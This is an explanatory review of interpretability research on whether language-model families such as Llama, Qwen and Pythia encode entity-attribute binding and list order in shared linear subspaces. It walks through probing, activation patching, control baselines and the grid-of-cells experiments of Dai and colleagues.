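# Do Llama, Qwen and other language-model families share a linear representation of discourse and relational structure?

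## What is being compared, and how

Llama, from Meta, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are families of large language models: neural networks that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. The members of a model family come from one developer and share a design and a training lineage. Several studies report that models from different families keep track of who is related to what in much the same geometric way. A text of two sentences is enough to show what such a claim involves:

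> Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

The names and cities come from an example in Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. The text mentions four cities, so to answer where Jose lives, a model has to keep Jose's cities apart from Sean's, and Jose's home apart from Jose's birthplace. Researchers call it binding when a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. Jose is an entity, "lives in" is a relation, and "Berlin" is the attribute that the relation ties to the entity. Numbering entities and relations in the order the text introduces them gives each city an entity index and a relation index. Berlin and Austin both have entity index 2, but Berlin has relation index 2 and Austin has relation index 1.

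A model cannot have learned the answer in training, because Sean and Jose are not specific people. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) conclude in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that, since the text sets up the pairing, a model must hold it in the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text, not in its weights, the permanent numbers that training fixes.

### From words to vectors

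A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer it has one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, and in both models an activation contains 4,096 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Berlin" can contain information about "Jose" and "lives in", but the activation at "Jose" can't contain information about "Berlin". The attribute's token, here "Berlin", is therefore a natural place to look for the pairing.

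To test whether the activation at "Berlin" carries the entity index, a researcher collects activations from many texts of this sort, labels each one, and fits a linear probe:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w a list of 4,096 weights, b a constant and ŷ the predicted label. If the predictions hold up on texts that played no part in the fitting, the label is linearly decodable. The usual score for numerical labels is R², the share of variation in the label that the predictions account for:

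R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average label. The four cities have entity indices 1, 1, 2 and 2. Predictions of 1.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.2 leave squared errors that add up to 0.10, against a total variation of 1.0, so R² is 0.9. A probe that gave 1.5 for every city would score 0, and one that did worse than that would score below 0, which does happen when researchers carry a probe to new material.

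The weights w also define a direction in the activation space. The direction from a probe for the entity index and the direction from a probe for the relation index together span a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. An activation's projection onto this subspace is described by two coordinates instead of 4,096. With perfect probes, Phoenix would be at (1, 1), Perm at (1, 2), Austin at (2, 1) and Berlin at (2, 2), and Dai and colleagues find a grid of this sort in both Llama 3 and Qwen3. However, when the axes of such a plot are the probes for the two indices, a high R² already guarantees something like a grid, so the plot is not a second, independent finding.

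A probe shows that a researcher can read a label off the activations, but not that the model's output depends on it. The standard test for that is patching, which means replacing or shifting an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some of its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". In the two-person text, the analogous test would shift the activation at "Berlin" along the entity direction, from 2 towards 1, then ask where Sean lives. If later layers rely on that direction, "Berlin" should become more likely as an answer.

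The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the originals are necessary. If the answer requires two components to work together, restoring only one won't bring it back, but corrupting either will remove it, so only the second test identifies them as important. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt used to obtain it.

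### Three things called structure

Researchers use "structure" and "relation" to mean at least three different things, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

Bindings are the pairings that a text sets up, such as Jose with Berlin. Swapping Jose's name with that of the other man in the text changes every binding, though the text still contains exactly the same words.

Discourse relations link stretches of text. A clause such as "because he found work there" gives a reason for the clause before it, so a causal relation holds between the two. Linguists have not agreed on one list of these relations. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore merges the labels of four competing annotation frameworks into 17 classes to allow comparison across corpora. Its probe takes in attention scores,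 which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, and passes them through a small two-layer network. Because of this design, its results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 cannot show that discourse relations occupy a linear subspace of the activations.

Dai and colleagues use "discourse relation" for the link between a table and the country where it was made, which this report calls a binding. Their results concern entities and attributes and do not address cause or contrast.

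Models can also recall relations they learned in training, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet, without being given them in the text. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that for a variety of relations, an affine function, W·s + b, approximates the mapping from the subject's vector s ("Miles Davis") to the object's vector ("trumpet"). Each relation has its own matrix W and constant vector b. "Linear" here describes a map between two items, whereas in the binding experiments it describes where a label is located within a single activation, and a model could have either property without the other.

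### Why the coordinates do not line up

The entity direction that a probe finds in Llama 3 8B can't be meaningfully compared entry by entry with the one found in Qwen3-8B. Both directions are lists of 4,096 numbers, but each model's coordinates are arbitrary.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that the activations of a transformer, the design that both families use, can be rotated without changing the network's output. If Q is a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity, every activation h (a row vector) can be replaced with hQ, and each weight matrix W that takes in the activation with QᵀW. Their product is unchanged because (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. Matrices whose output is added to the activation are multiplied by Q on the right. The normalization step between layers, which divides an activation by its length, commutes with rotation because rotation preserves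 length. The rotated network gives the same output for every input, but its entity direction is rotated by Q. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1). Comparing directions number by number can therefore make two equivalent networks look unrelated.

The proof first absorbs the normalization's scale factors into neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, leaves the scale factors where they are and shows that one can still shuffle the coordinates and flip their signs without changing what the model computes. For example, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in an equivalent one. When Sweeney applied such relabellings to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs changed by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error.

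Those are redescriptions of a single model, but separate training runs appear to produce the same effect on their own. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starting points. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. A tool built to reconstruct the activations of one copy did worse on another copy than a constant guess. After a single fitted rotation, its explained variance came within 0.025 of what it reached on the original copy. McCann leaves open whether this holds above 10 billion parameters.

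The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some become special during training, an effect that earlier work attributes to Adam, the optimizer usually used to update weights. Sweeney also found that models descended from the same base mostly keep the same coordinates, with retention of 96.2% to 100% across the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill lineages. But a shared family name does not guarantee a common coordinate system. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from separate pretraining runs, and no full matching of their coordinates survived a test on held-out data.

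Two models often differ in width, so their lists of activations have different lengths. They can also differ in depth. Layer 15, for example, is nearly halfway up Llama 3 8B but only about four tenths of the way up Qwen3-8B. One tokenizer may keep a city's name whole while another splits it, which leaves no single activation "at the city" to compare. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using only single-token names.

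### Five kinds of agreement

Cross-family agreement therefore has to mean something that survives a change of coordinates. Researchers test for five such things.

| Kind of agreement | What the researcher checks | In the two-person text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A linear probe for the same label succeeds in each model, with separately fitted weights | Both models' activations at "Berlin" reveal whose city it is |
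| Arrangement | The projected points form the same pattern | The four cities form a grid in both |
| Distance | Pairs of inputs that lie close together in one model do so in the other | Berlin is nearer to Austin than to Perm in both, or in neither |
| Patching | The same shift, made in each model's own subspace, has the same effect on the output | Moving "Berlin" to entity 1 makes it Sean's home in both |
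| Transfer | A map between the two models, fitted on other text, carries the subspace across | Llama's plane, once mapped, works as a plane in Qwen |

Two models can agree in decoding but differ in arrangement. Suppose models A and B read the text with a third person, Ana, added. In A, the representations of the three people's cities cluster at three points along a line, in order of mention. In B, they cluster at the corners of a triangle. A linear classifier that picks the highest of three scores can tell the people apart in either model, but only A places the second person between the first and the third.

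Now suppose both models arrange the same four cities in a grid, but B's grid is ten times longer along the entity axis. In A, Berlin is at distance 1 from both Austin and Perm, but in B it is at distance 1 from Austin and 10 from Perm. A probe compensates for the stretch with smaller weights, so R² and the projected pattern stay the same even though the distances differ. Some measures of similarity between whole representation spaces, those based on canonical correlation, are also unaffected by any invertible linear stretching. Centred kernel alignment is unaffected by rotation but does change with the stretch.

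Even matching distances are little evidence that a model uses the structure. B might contain the same plane, to scale, but if its later layers get the pairing from somewhere else, shifting "Berlin" within the plane would not change B's output. Similar cases occur in real models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into component features and deleted them in groups of equal size. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the True/False answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

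A study may also test one family more thoroughly than another. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), probes recover a running count and its position in the sequence with an R² of 0.9998, close to the maximum, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's layer-by-layer patching audit covers only the Qwen model, and the high R² in Llama cannot substitute for patching results in that model.

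Transfer can fail even where patching succeeds in both models. A map learned from encyclopedia sentences is unlikely to get the entity direction right if few of those sentences are about who lives where. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran the fullest test across families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted affine maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions, which are added to the activations to change the output, kept 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps may explain some of that loss, since their R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and only 0.13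 to 0.47 on texts about the two concepts. Neither concept is a binding, so the figures indicate what the method can achieve more than what results it would give for Jose and Berlin.

These results also show that a row in the table does not necessarily presuppose the rows above it. A direction may transfer well for reading but poorly for changing the output. Even within a single model, a direction that works well for reading may be less effective for changing the output. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction moved the answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average true and average false activations, at the same side effect on unrelated text. Some transfer results also come from within a single family, so they don't show whether different families share a representation. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model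 Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2.

### Control labels and random baselines

A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,096 adjustable weights, so it can score well by memorizing labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the classic check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it fixed across all sentences, and trained a second probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, only memorization can produce a good score. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden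 layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and made the result much harder to interpret, which is one reason linear probes remain popular.

Within a year, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) criticized this design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They objected that such a control gives "love" a single label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the best possible model for the control simply memorizes each word's label. The mismatch is worse for bindings, because Berlin belongs to Jose in one text and to Sean in the next, and memorizing words would not help a probe much. Position is a greater problem, because if the second person always appears in the second sentence, a probe that only detects how late a word appears in the text will score perfectly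 on the entity index.

Controls can test whether a probe is relying only on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given activation will recover the right answer, a label that varies with position. One control assigns a single random label to all activations at the same position, so a probe can learn it only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between label and position but removes any other link between label and activation. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control. The average margin in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B.

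*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two other baselines, each with a narrower purpose. The first is a classifier trained only on short strings of characters from the text, without the language model, to measure how well surface wording alone predicts the labels. The second uses a random matrix to compress the model's activations to 64 numbers. Because a random projection retains some of the original information, its score is not a chance level, and a good score does not mean that the probe has found nothing.

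Testing on held-out data remains the simplest safeguard against mistaking memorization for a real result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that 426 of 591 probes that fitted their training examples well had only memorized them. A linear probe can also fail because the information takes another form. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the final answer of the model DeepSeek-R1 with 31.85% accuracy, little better than the 28.24% of a control with random labels, while a probe that could weigh tokens against one another reached 87.98%.

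Interventions need their own baselines, because any large enough change to a model's activations can change its output. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the vector that separates the first person–country pair in a text from the second, and used it to swap the two countries' bindings in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from 0.99 and 1.00 for the two people to 0.00 and 0.03. When they also swapped the people's bindings, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. With random vectors in the same procedure, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher throughout. For maps between models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others, and compares it with a random direction and a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs show how well a map can do by chance,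 since one with millions of adjustable entries can match almost any short list of concepts.

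## The order of entities in a list

In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, a text places Alice in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They propose that the activations at "Alice" and "France" carry one abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and that those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. On this account, the labels don't depend on the particular names or countries, and the model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the attribute whose label matches his. Feng and Steinhardt use binding IDs to explain how they could swap two countries' bindings in LLaMA 30B by adding a vector to one activation and subtracting it from another.

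In this account each activation is a sum of two parts:

activation at the entity of pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute of pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first part depends only on the word, and the second only on the pair it belongs to. An entity and its attribute share the index k, although b_E(k) and b_A(k) can be different vectors. Researchers cannot observe either vector alone, but they can estimate differences between pairs. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries vary at random, the part that depends on the country averages out, leaving b_A(2) − b_A(1), the vector that swaps the bindings.

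### Two tests of binding IDs

The account makes two predictions that a model could easily violate. The first, factorizability, is that the activation at "France" contains the country and the label of its pair, and nothing else that affects the answer. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA 30B on a second text with different people and countries, then copied the activations at its first country into the first text. They held the activations at the other names and countries fixed so that the change could not spread through them. The model now placed Alice in the capital of the new country and still placed Bob in Bangkok. If the activation at a country had instead contained the name of the person who lives there, the copied activation would have contained a name from the second text, and the model would have found no country matching Alice. When they replaced the activations at the first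 name as well as the first country, the model gave the right city for the new person, but when asked about Alice it spread the probability almost evenly over the candidates.

The other prediction is position independence: the model should match labels, not places in the text. Pythia and LLaMA models both use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position within each attention step and do not store it in the activation. A researcher can therefore change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two people's activations. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas they would have reversed if it had paired each person with the nearest country. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country appeared later, regardless of which person the question was about. Feng and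 Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent text and correct for it in their accuracy scores.

Position independence does not rule out a label that depends on order. A model could store "second" in Bob's activation when it first processes the sentence, and moving the activation afterwards would not remove that label. In the two-person texts, the second person always lives in the second country, so both tests would give the same results whether the label meant "second" or "the pair that contains Bob".

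Another experiment suggests that the labels are points in a continuous space rather than items from a fixed list. Using LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' labels, then added new vectors that they made by combining label differences from three-pair texts in various proportions. When the two pairs' vectors were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. When the vectors were far apart, accuracy was high again, even for combinations with negative proportions that never occur in normal processing. Random vectors did not work as labels. The labels therefore occupy a particular subspace, and the model can distinguish two of them only if they are far enough apart.

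### Pythia and LLaMA

To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs and rotated the labels, so that the first pair got the second pair's label, and so on. The answers rotated accordingly in every sufficiently large model they tested from LLaMA and from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The effect grew more reliable with size, and the smaller models did not show it. This is agreement in patching, because they estimated the labels separately in each model and did not compare the label vectors across the two families.

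Within LLaMA 30B, the labels also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in the three-pair version of the capitals task and replaced them with label differences from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own labels and 0.30 with no labels, against a chance level of 0.33. Labels from a version that lists all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, so the mechanism does not require a person and a country to share a clause. Accuracy was 0.80 with labels from a task about favourite foods, 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and only 0.47 with labels from biographies, whose attributes span many tokens.

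The labels also affect answers that require some reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA 65B had to get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris, and from Paris to the favourite colour of the person living there. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79. Swapping the countries' labels reduced it to 0.25 and 0.28, and swapping the people's labels as well raised it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

A model can use binding IDs for one kind of text and a different method for another. Feng and Steinhardt found such an exception in a multiple-choice task, where Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model further trained on instructions, had to connect the letters A to E with the options "Positive" and "Negative". Copying the activations at the end of an option's text was almost enough to transfer the whole pairing of letter and option. Those activations therefore held the letter itself rather than an abstract label shared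 with the letter.

They speculate that large models from "two unrelated LM families" may be converging on the same representations. If both families mark pairs with vectors, that would fit this idea. But their results don't establish what the vectors encode, and the convergence would be more interesting if they encode which two entities belong together than if they encode only an entity's position in the list.

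### A direction along which order increases

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a representation of the entities' order in the model's activations. Each of their texts lists seven pairs, beginning like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the", which prompts the model for the object. The boxes are the entities and the objects are their attributes. Dai and colleagues collected the activation at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence from 1,000 such texts and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

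In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, a plot of the activations on the first two principal components shows the boxes arranged along the first component by their place in the list. The earliest and latest layers show no such pattern. Principal component analysis uses no labels, so this plot is better evidence than one whose axes are probes trained to find the order. Partial least squares, which does use the labels, gave almost the same result, and the first direction from either method predicted a box's place in the list nearly perfectly. Order is prominent partly because the 1,000 texts share the same sentence structure and differ only in their letters and objects. In ordinary prose, many other kinds of variation could account for the first component instead.

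Dai and colleagues then moved the activation of the first box along this direction, using the formula

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation and x* the edited one. The two rows of B are the two principal directions, so Bx gives the activation's coordinates in the plane, and Bᵀ converts plane coordinates back into a full-length vector. The step size v applies to the first direction, while the second receives a constant value. β is the number of steps, from 0 to 6, and α scales the whole edit. An activation that starts at coordinate c on the first direction ends at (1 + α)c + αβv. For Llama2-7B, α was 3 and v was 2.5, so each additional step moved the activation by 7.5 along that direction. The edit changes the coordinate from c to 4c even when β is 0, so the informative comparison is between successive values of β.

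Without the edit, the answer is the first object in the list. If the direction encodes order and the model uses it, one step should change the answer to the second object, two steps to the third, and so on. Three of Dai and colleagues' examples from Llama2-7B show how closely the answers follow this prediction:

| Objects in the order of the text | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
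|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |
| cross, ice, ring, plane, clock, paper, engine | ice | ring | ring | clock | paper | engine |

Fifteen of the 18 answers match, and the other three are off by one place. According to Dai and colleagues, the misses occur because each place in the list corresponds to a range of coordinates rather than a single point. A step can therefore end in the range where it started or skip over a narrow one.

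The same held on average over six sets of 1,000 texts. Some described boxes, and others described people who sell, apply, move, bring or push objects. For each object, Dai and colleagues measured the change in its logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. As the number of steps grew, the score of the original answer fell. The score of every other object rose, peaked near the number of steps corresponding to its place in the list, and then fell again. A random disruption would be unlikely to produce peaks that follow the order of the list. The edit worked best between layers 7 and 15, which overlap with the layers where the plots show the ordering.

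They obtained a similar result without choosing a step size by hand. They averaged the difference, within the plane, between the activations of boxes at a later place in the list and those of boxes at the first place, then added it to the first box's activation. Adding the difference for the fourth place made the model answer with the fourth object more often.

### Five models from three families

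Dai and colleagues report the ordering direction in five models from three families. Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Float-7B are all Llama models, though Float-7B is one that other researchers trained further. The other two are Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The evidence is also much more extensive for Llama. Dai and colleagues show patching results on several kinds of sentence for all three Llama models. For Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, an appendix has layer-by-layer plots of the activations and patching results for the box texts only. They describe the patterns as similar, but give no numbers for these two models and no measure of how similar the patterns are. The study therefore supports agreement between the families in how activations are arranged and in the effects of patching, but only on one sentence template and as judged by eye.

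The sizes of the effects can't be compared across models either. Dai and colleagues chose the layer, v and α separately for each model. One step has a length of 7.5 in Llama2-7B, 12.75 in Float-7B and 1.3 in Llama3-8B, but activations in different models have different scales, so these lengths aren't comparable. Their own comparison of Float-7B with Llama2-7B is also doubtful. They conclude that further training made Float-7B more sensitive to the ordering direction, because the score of the fifth object rose by about 10 in Float-7B and about 5 in Llama2-7B. But v was almost the same in both models, while α was 5 in Float-7B and 3 in Llama2-7B. The edit to Float-7B was therefore 1.7 times as large, which could account for much of the difference.

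Later studies add newer Qwen models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They swapped activations between versions of a story that put the same word at different positions in the order. The answer changed to the other drink, as expected if the activations encode "first" and "second" independently of the word. Dai and colleagues had edited only the activations in the unfinished sentence at the end, so they could not show how a model encodes order while it processes the list. Prakash and colleagues found the order codes in the story itself, at the tokens for the characters, containers and drinks. Because the stories have only two characters, however, the experiments cannot test whether a third position would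 lie further along the same line.

### Order, token position and binding

Later boxes also have later token positions, so the direction could encode token position rather than the order of the boxes, which would be a much less surprising finding.

Dai and colleagues first tested this by putting filler phrases of different lengths, such as "OK" or "I will find out that", in front of the list. The filler shifts every box to a later token without changing the order of the boxes. The coordinate on the ordering direction barely correlated with the length of the filler but correlated strongly with the box's place in the list. This rules out a code for absolute position, but not a count of tokens from the first box, because the filler leaves the distances within the list unchanged.

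Two other controls do change those distances. In one, Dai and colleagues inserted repeated copies of a fixed sentence so that boxes with different places in the list appeared at the same token position. The activations still lined up by order. In the other, they inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, so that an "ah" occupied the second box's original token position. If one step along the direction meant a shift to that token position, the model should no longer have answered with the second object, but the edit had much the same effect as before. Together, the three controls are good evidence that the direction encodes order rather than a count of tokens. The interjection experiment used the layer and step size chosen for Llama2-7B, and Dai and colleagues report none of these controls for Qwen or Pythia.

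Dai and colleagues' last control tested whether the direction encodes binding, meaning which object belongs to which box. They rewrote the texts so that the boxes and objects appeared in the same order but were unrelated. The text mentions an apple, says that a box is somewhere else, and describes the next object and box as "scattered around". If the direction encoded binding, the match between an object's coordinate and that of the corresponding box should have largely disappeared, but it became only slightly weaker. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, and perhaps a little information about the relation.

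A model might pair an apple with the box in the next phrase whatever the text says about them. The rewritten texts do not rule this out, since the first object still comes with the first box. Dai and colleagues also tested lists in which several objects are in the same box, for example seven objects in three boxes, and found that objects tended to be closer on the ordering direction to their own box than to other boxes. Binding could explain this pattern, but order alone would also produce much of it, because in those lists the later objects are always in the later boxes. A list that put the first and last objects in the same box would separate the two explanations better.

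The code these experiments find in Llama, Qwen and Pythia is therefore mainly a code for order. It is useful for binding because the third object in such lists is in the third box, so a model that marks both as "third" can match them. Feng and Steinhardt's labels may well be the same code, since the number of a pair in their texts is also its position. Later work by Dai and colleagues extends the code to two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation.

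### How attention uses the order code

Feng and Steinhardt suspected that attention heads compare the labels. An attention head computes one vector, the query, from the current token and another, the key, from each earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for order in these vectors. They used 3,000 texts with nine pairs of objects and boxes, and asked which box contained a given object. They averaged the products of queries and keys for boxes in the same place in the list as the object in the question, then subtracted the same average for boxes in other places. The difference is the part of the comparison that depends on order.

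In nine heads of Llama 3.1-8B that often attended to the correct box, the part of the queries and keys that encodes order usually occupied two or three dimensions. Queries and keys for the same place in the list clustered together, which allows a head to match them. Swapping the order coordinates of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues show corresponding interventions for Qwen3-4B, again only as plots in an appendix.

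The heads compared identity as well as order. A second subspace, usually of nine or ten dimensions, carried the identity of the object in the question, and moving most of the attention required changing both subspaces. This fits the finding in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models need other cues.

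Two models may not need much in common to develop an order code of this kind. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a small transformer and a plain feed-forward network without attention from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities. After training, swapping the estimated binding IDs changed the answer to the other pair's attribute in 100% of trials in both networks. The training data made more difference than the architecture. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five words, and 44% when every word appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

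If these results extend to large models, Llama, Qwen and Pythia could each have learned to mark pairs because their training texts combine so many different names and things. The models would not need to be alike in more specific ways. But Li and Webb's sequences contain only two pairs, so "first" and "second" would again be enough to label them. The feed-forward network also has separate input weights for each position in the sequence, so it has information about a word's position from the start.

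## The grid of entities and relations in Llama 3 and Qwen3

A single number for order is not enough when a text gives both Jose's birthplace and his home, because Austin and Berlin belong to the same person. Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that a model gives each attribute two coordinates in a small linear subspace, an entity index and a relation index. Each pair of indices has its own region, or cell, and the model answers a question by identifying which cell to read. They tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and concluded that the arrangement is a general property of language models from different families.

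### Twelve attributes in every story

Each text has three entities and four relations, so a model must keep twelve attributes apart. In the city domain, three people each have a birthplace, a home, a city they love and a city they dislike. In the country domain, the entities are products, each with a country of manufacture, a country of design, an export market and a country that bans it. The other three domains cover jobs, objects, and family and work relationships.

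Dai and colleagues drew the entities and attributes from short lists of single-token words (47 names and 20 cities, for instance), so Berlin could appear in any cell. They put the facts in a table, turned it into plain sentences, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the sentences as a short story. Each domain has 1,000 stories, with 12,000 labelled attributes in total.

If the story gives the first person's birthplace before their home, every birthplace in the story has relation index 1, even in later sentences that give the home first.

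### Partial least squares

An ordinary regression from 4,096 numbers to two indices has a great deal of freedom to fit noise. Partial least squares limits that freedom by first compressing each activation to a few numbers, which it chooses with the labels in view. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row and Y a matrix with the two indices of each attribute, both centred on their averages. The method looks for a direction w in activation space and a weighting c of the two indices that make the following as large as possible:

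cov(Xw, Yc), with w and c of length 1

The numbers Xw are the first component. The method then removes from X whatever the first component predicts, searches the remainder in the same way for a second component, and so on. A regression on these components predicts the two indices. Unlike in principal component analysis, a direction along which X varies little can come first if it tracks the entity index closely.

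In Llama3-8B-Instruct, roughly two to five components were enough for a near-perfect fit. The fit was best in the middle layers, around layer 15, and poorer at layers 5 and 25. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations on the first two components, attributes of the same entity lined up in one direction and attributes of the same relation in another. The curves and plots for Qwen3-8B were similar. As a control against memorization, Dai and colleagues fitted the method to random indices.

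### Moving an attribute to another cell

In the patching experiments, the question is an analogy that pairs Sean with Perm and leaves the model to complete the pair for Jose. The model has to infer from "Perm" that the question is about current homes. If the question were instead direct ("Jose is now living in"), a model could answer by copying whatever followed those words in the story.

One experiment maps out the plane. Dai and colleagues took an attribute such as Berlin and moved its activation in the story towards many different points of the plane, using

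h* = h + α Wᵀ(p − Wh)

where W converts an activation to its coordinates, p is the target point and α sets how far to move. At each point they recorded the logit of "Berlin" for the question that Berlin answers. Repeating this for every attribute gives a map divided into cells in a rough grid. Each attribute scores highest near the centre of its own cell, and its score falls off smoothly towards the edges. In some domains a few of the twelve cells are missing from the map, and a closer look showed the scores of several attributes overlapping. Dai and colleagues attribute this to sparse sampling, imperfect settings and the squeeze into two dimensions, which would mean that the code needs more than a plane.

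They also disrupted the code without targeting a particular cell, by adding α WᵀWh to an attribute's activation. Accuracy dropped steeply as α grew in both models, while sending the same coordinates through a random matrix had little effect. This control can't show that the damage is specific to binding, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space will miss nearly everything the model uses. A subspace fitted in the same way to an unrelated label would be a fairer comparison.

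In their steering experiments, Dai and colleagues shifted the relation index of the worked example from 1 to 2. This should make the model answer with the second relation's attribute, as if the example had been about homes and not birthplaces. In both models and all five domains, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the expected answer rose. The same happened when they shifted the entity index at the name in the question, when they edited the last token before the answer, and when they used plain tables or plain sentences instead of stories. They chose the strength of the shift by searching values from 0.4 to 1.6, so the effects are probably close to the best obtainable. They report the effects as average logits before and after the edit, so we can't tell from them how often the answer switched.

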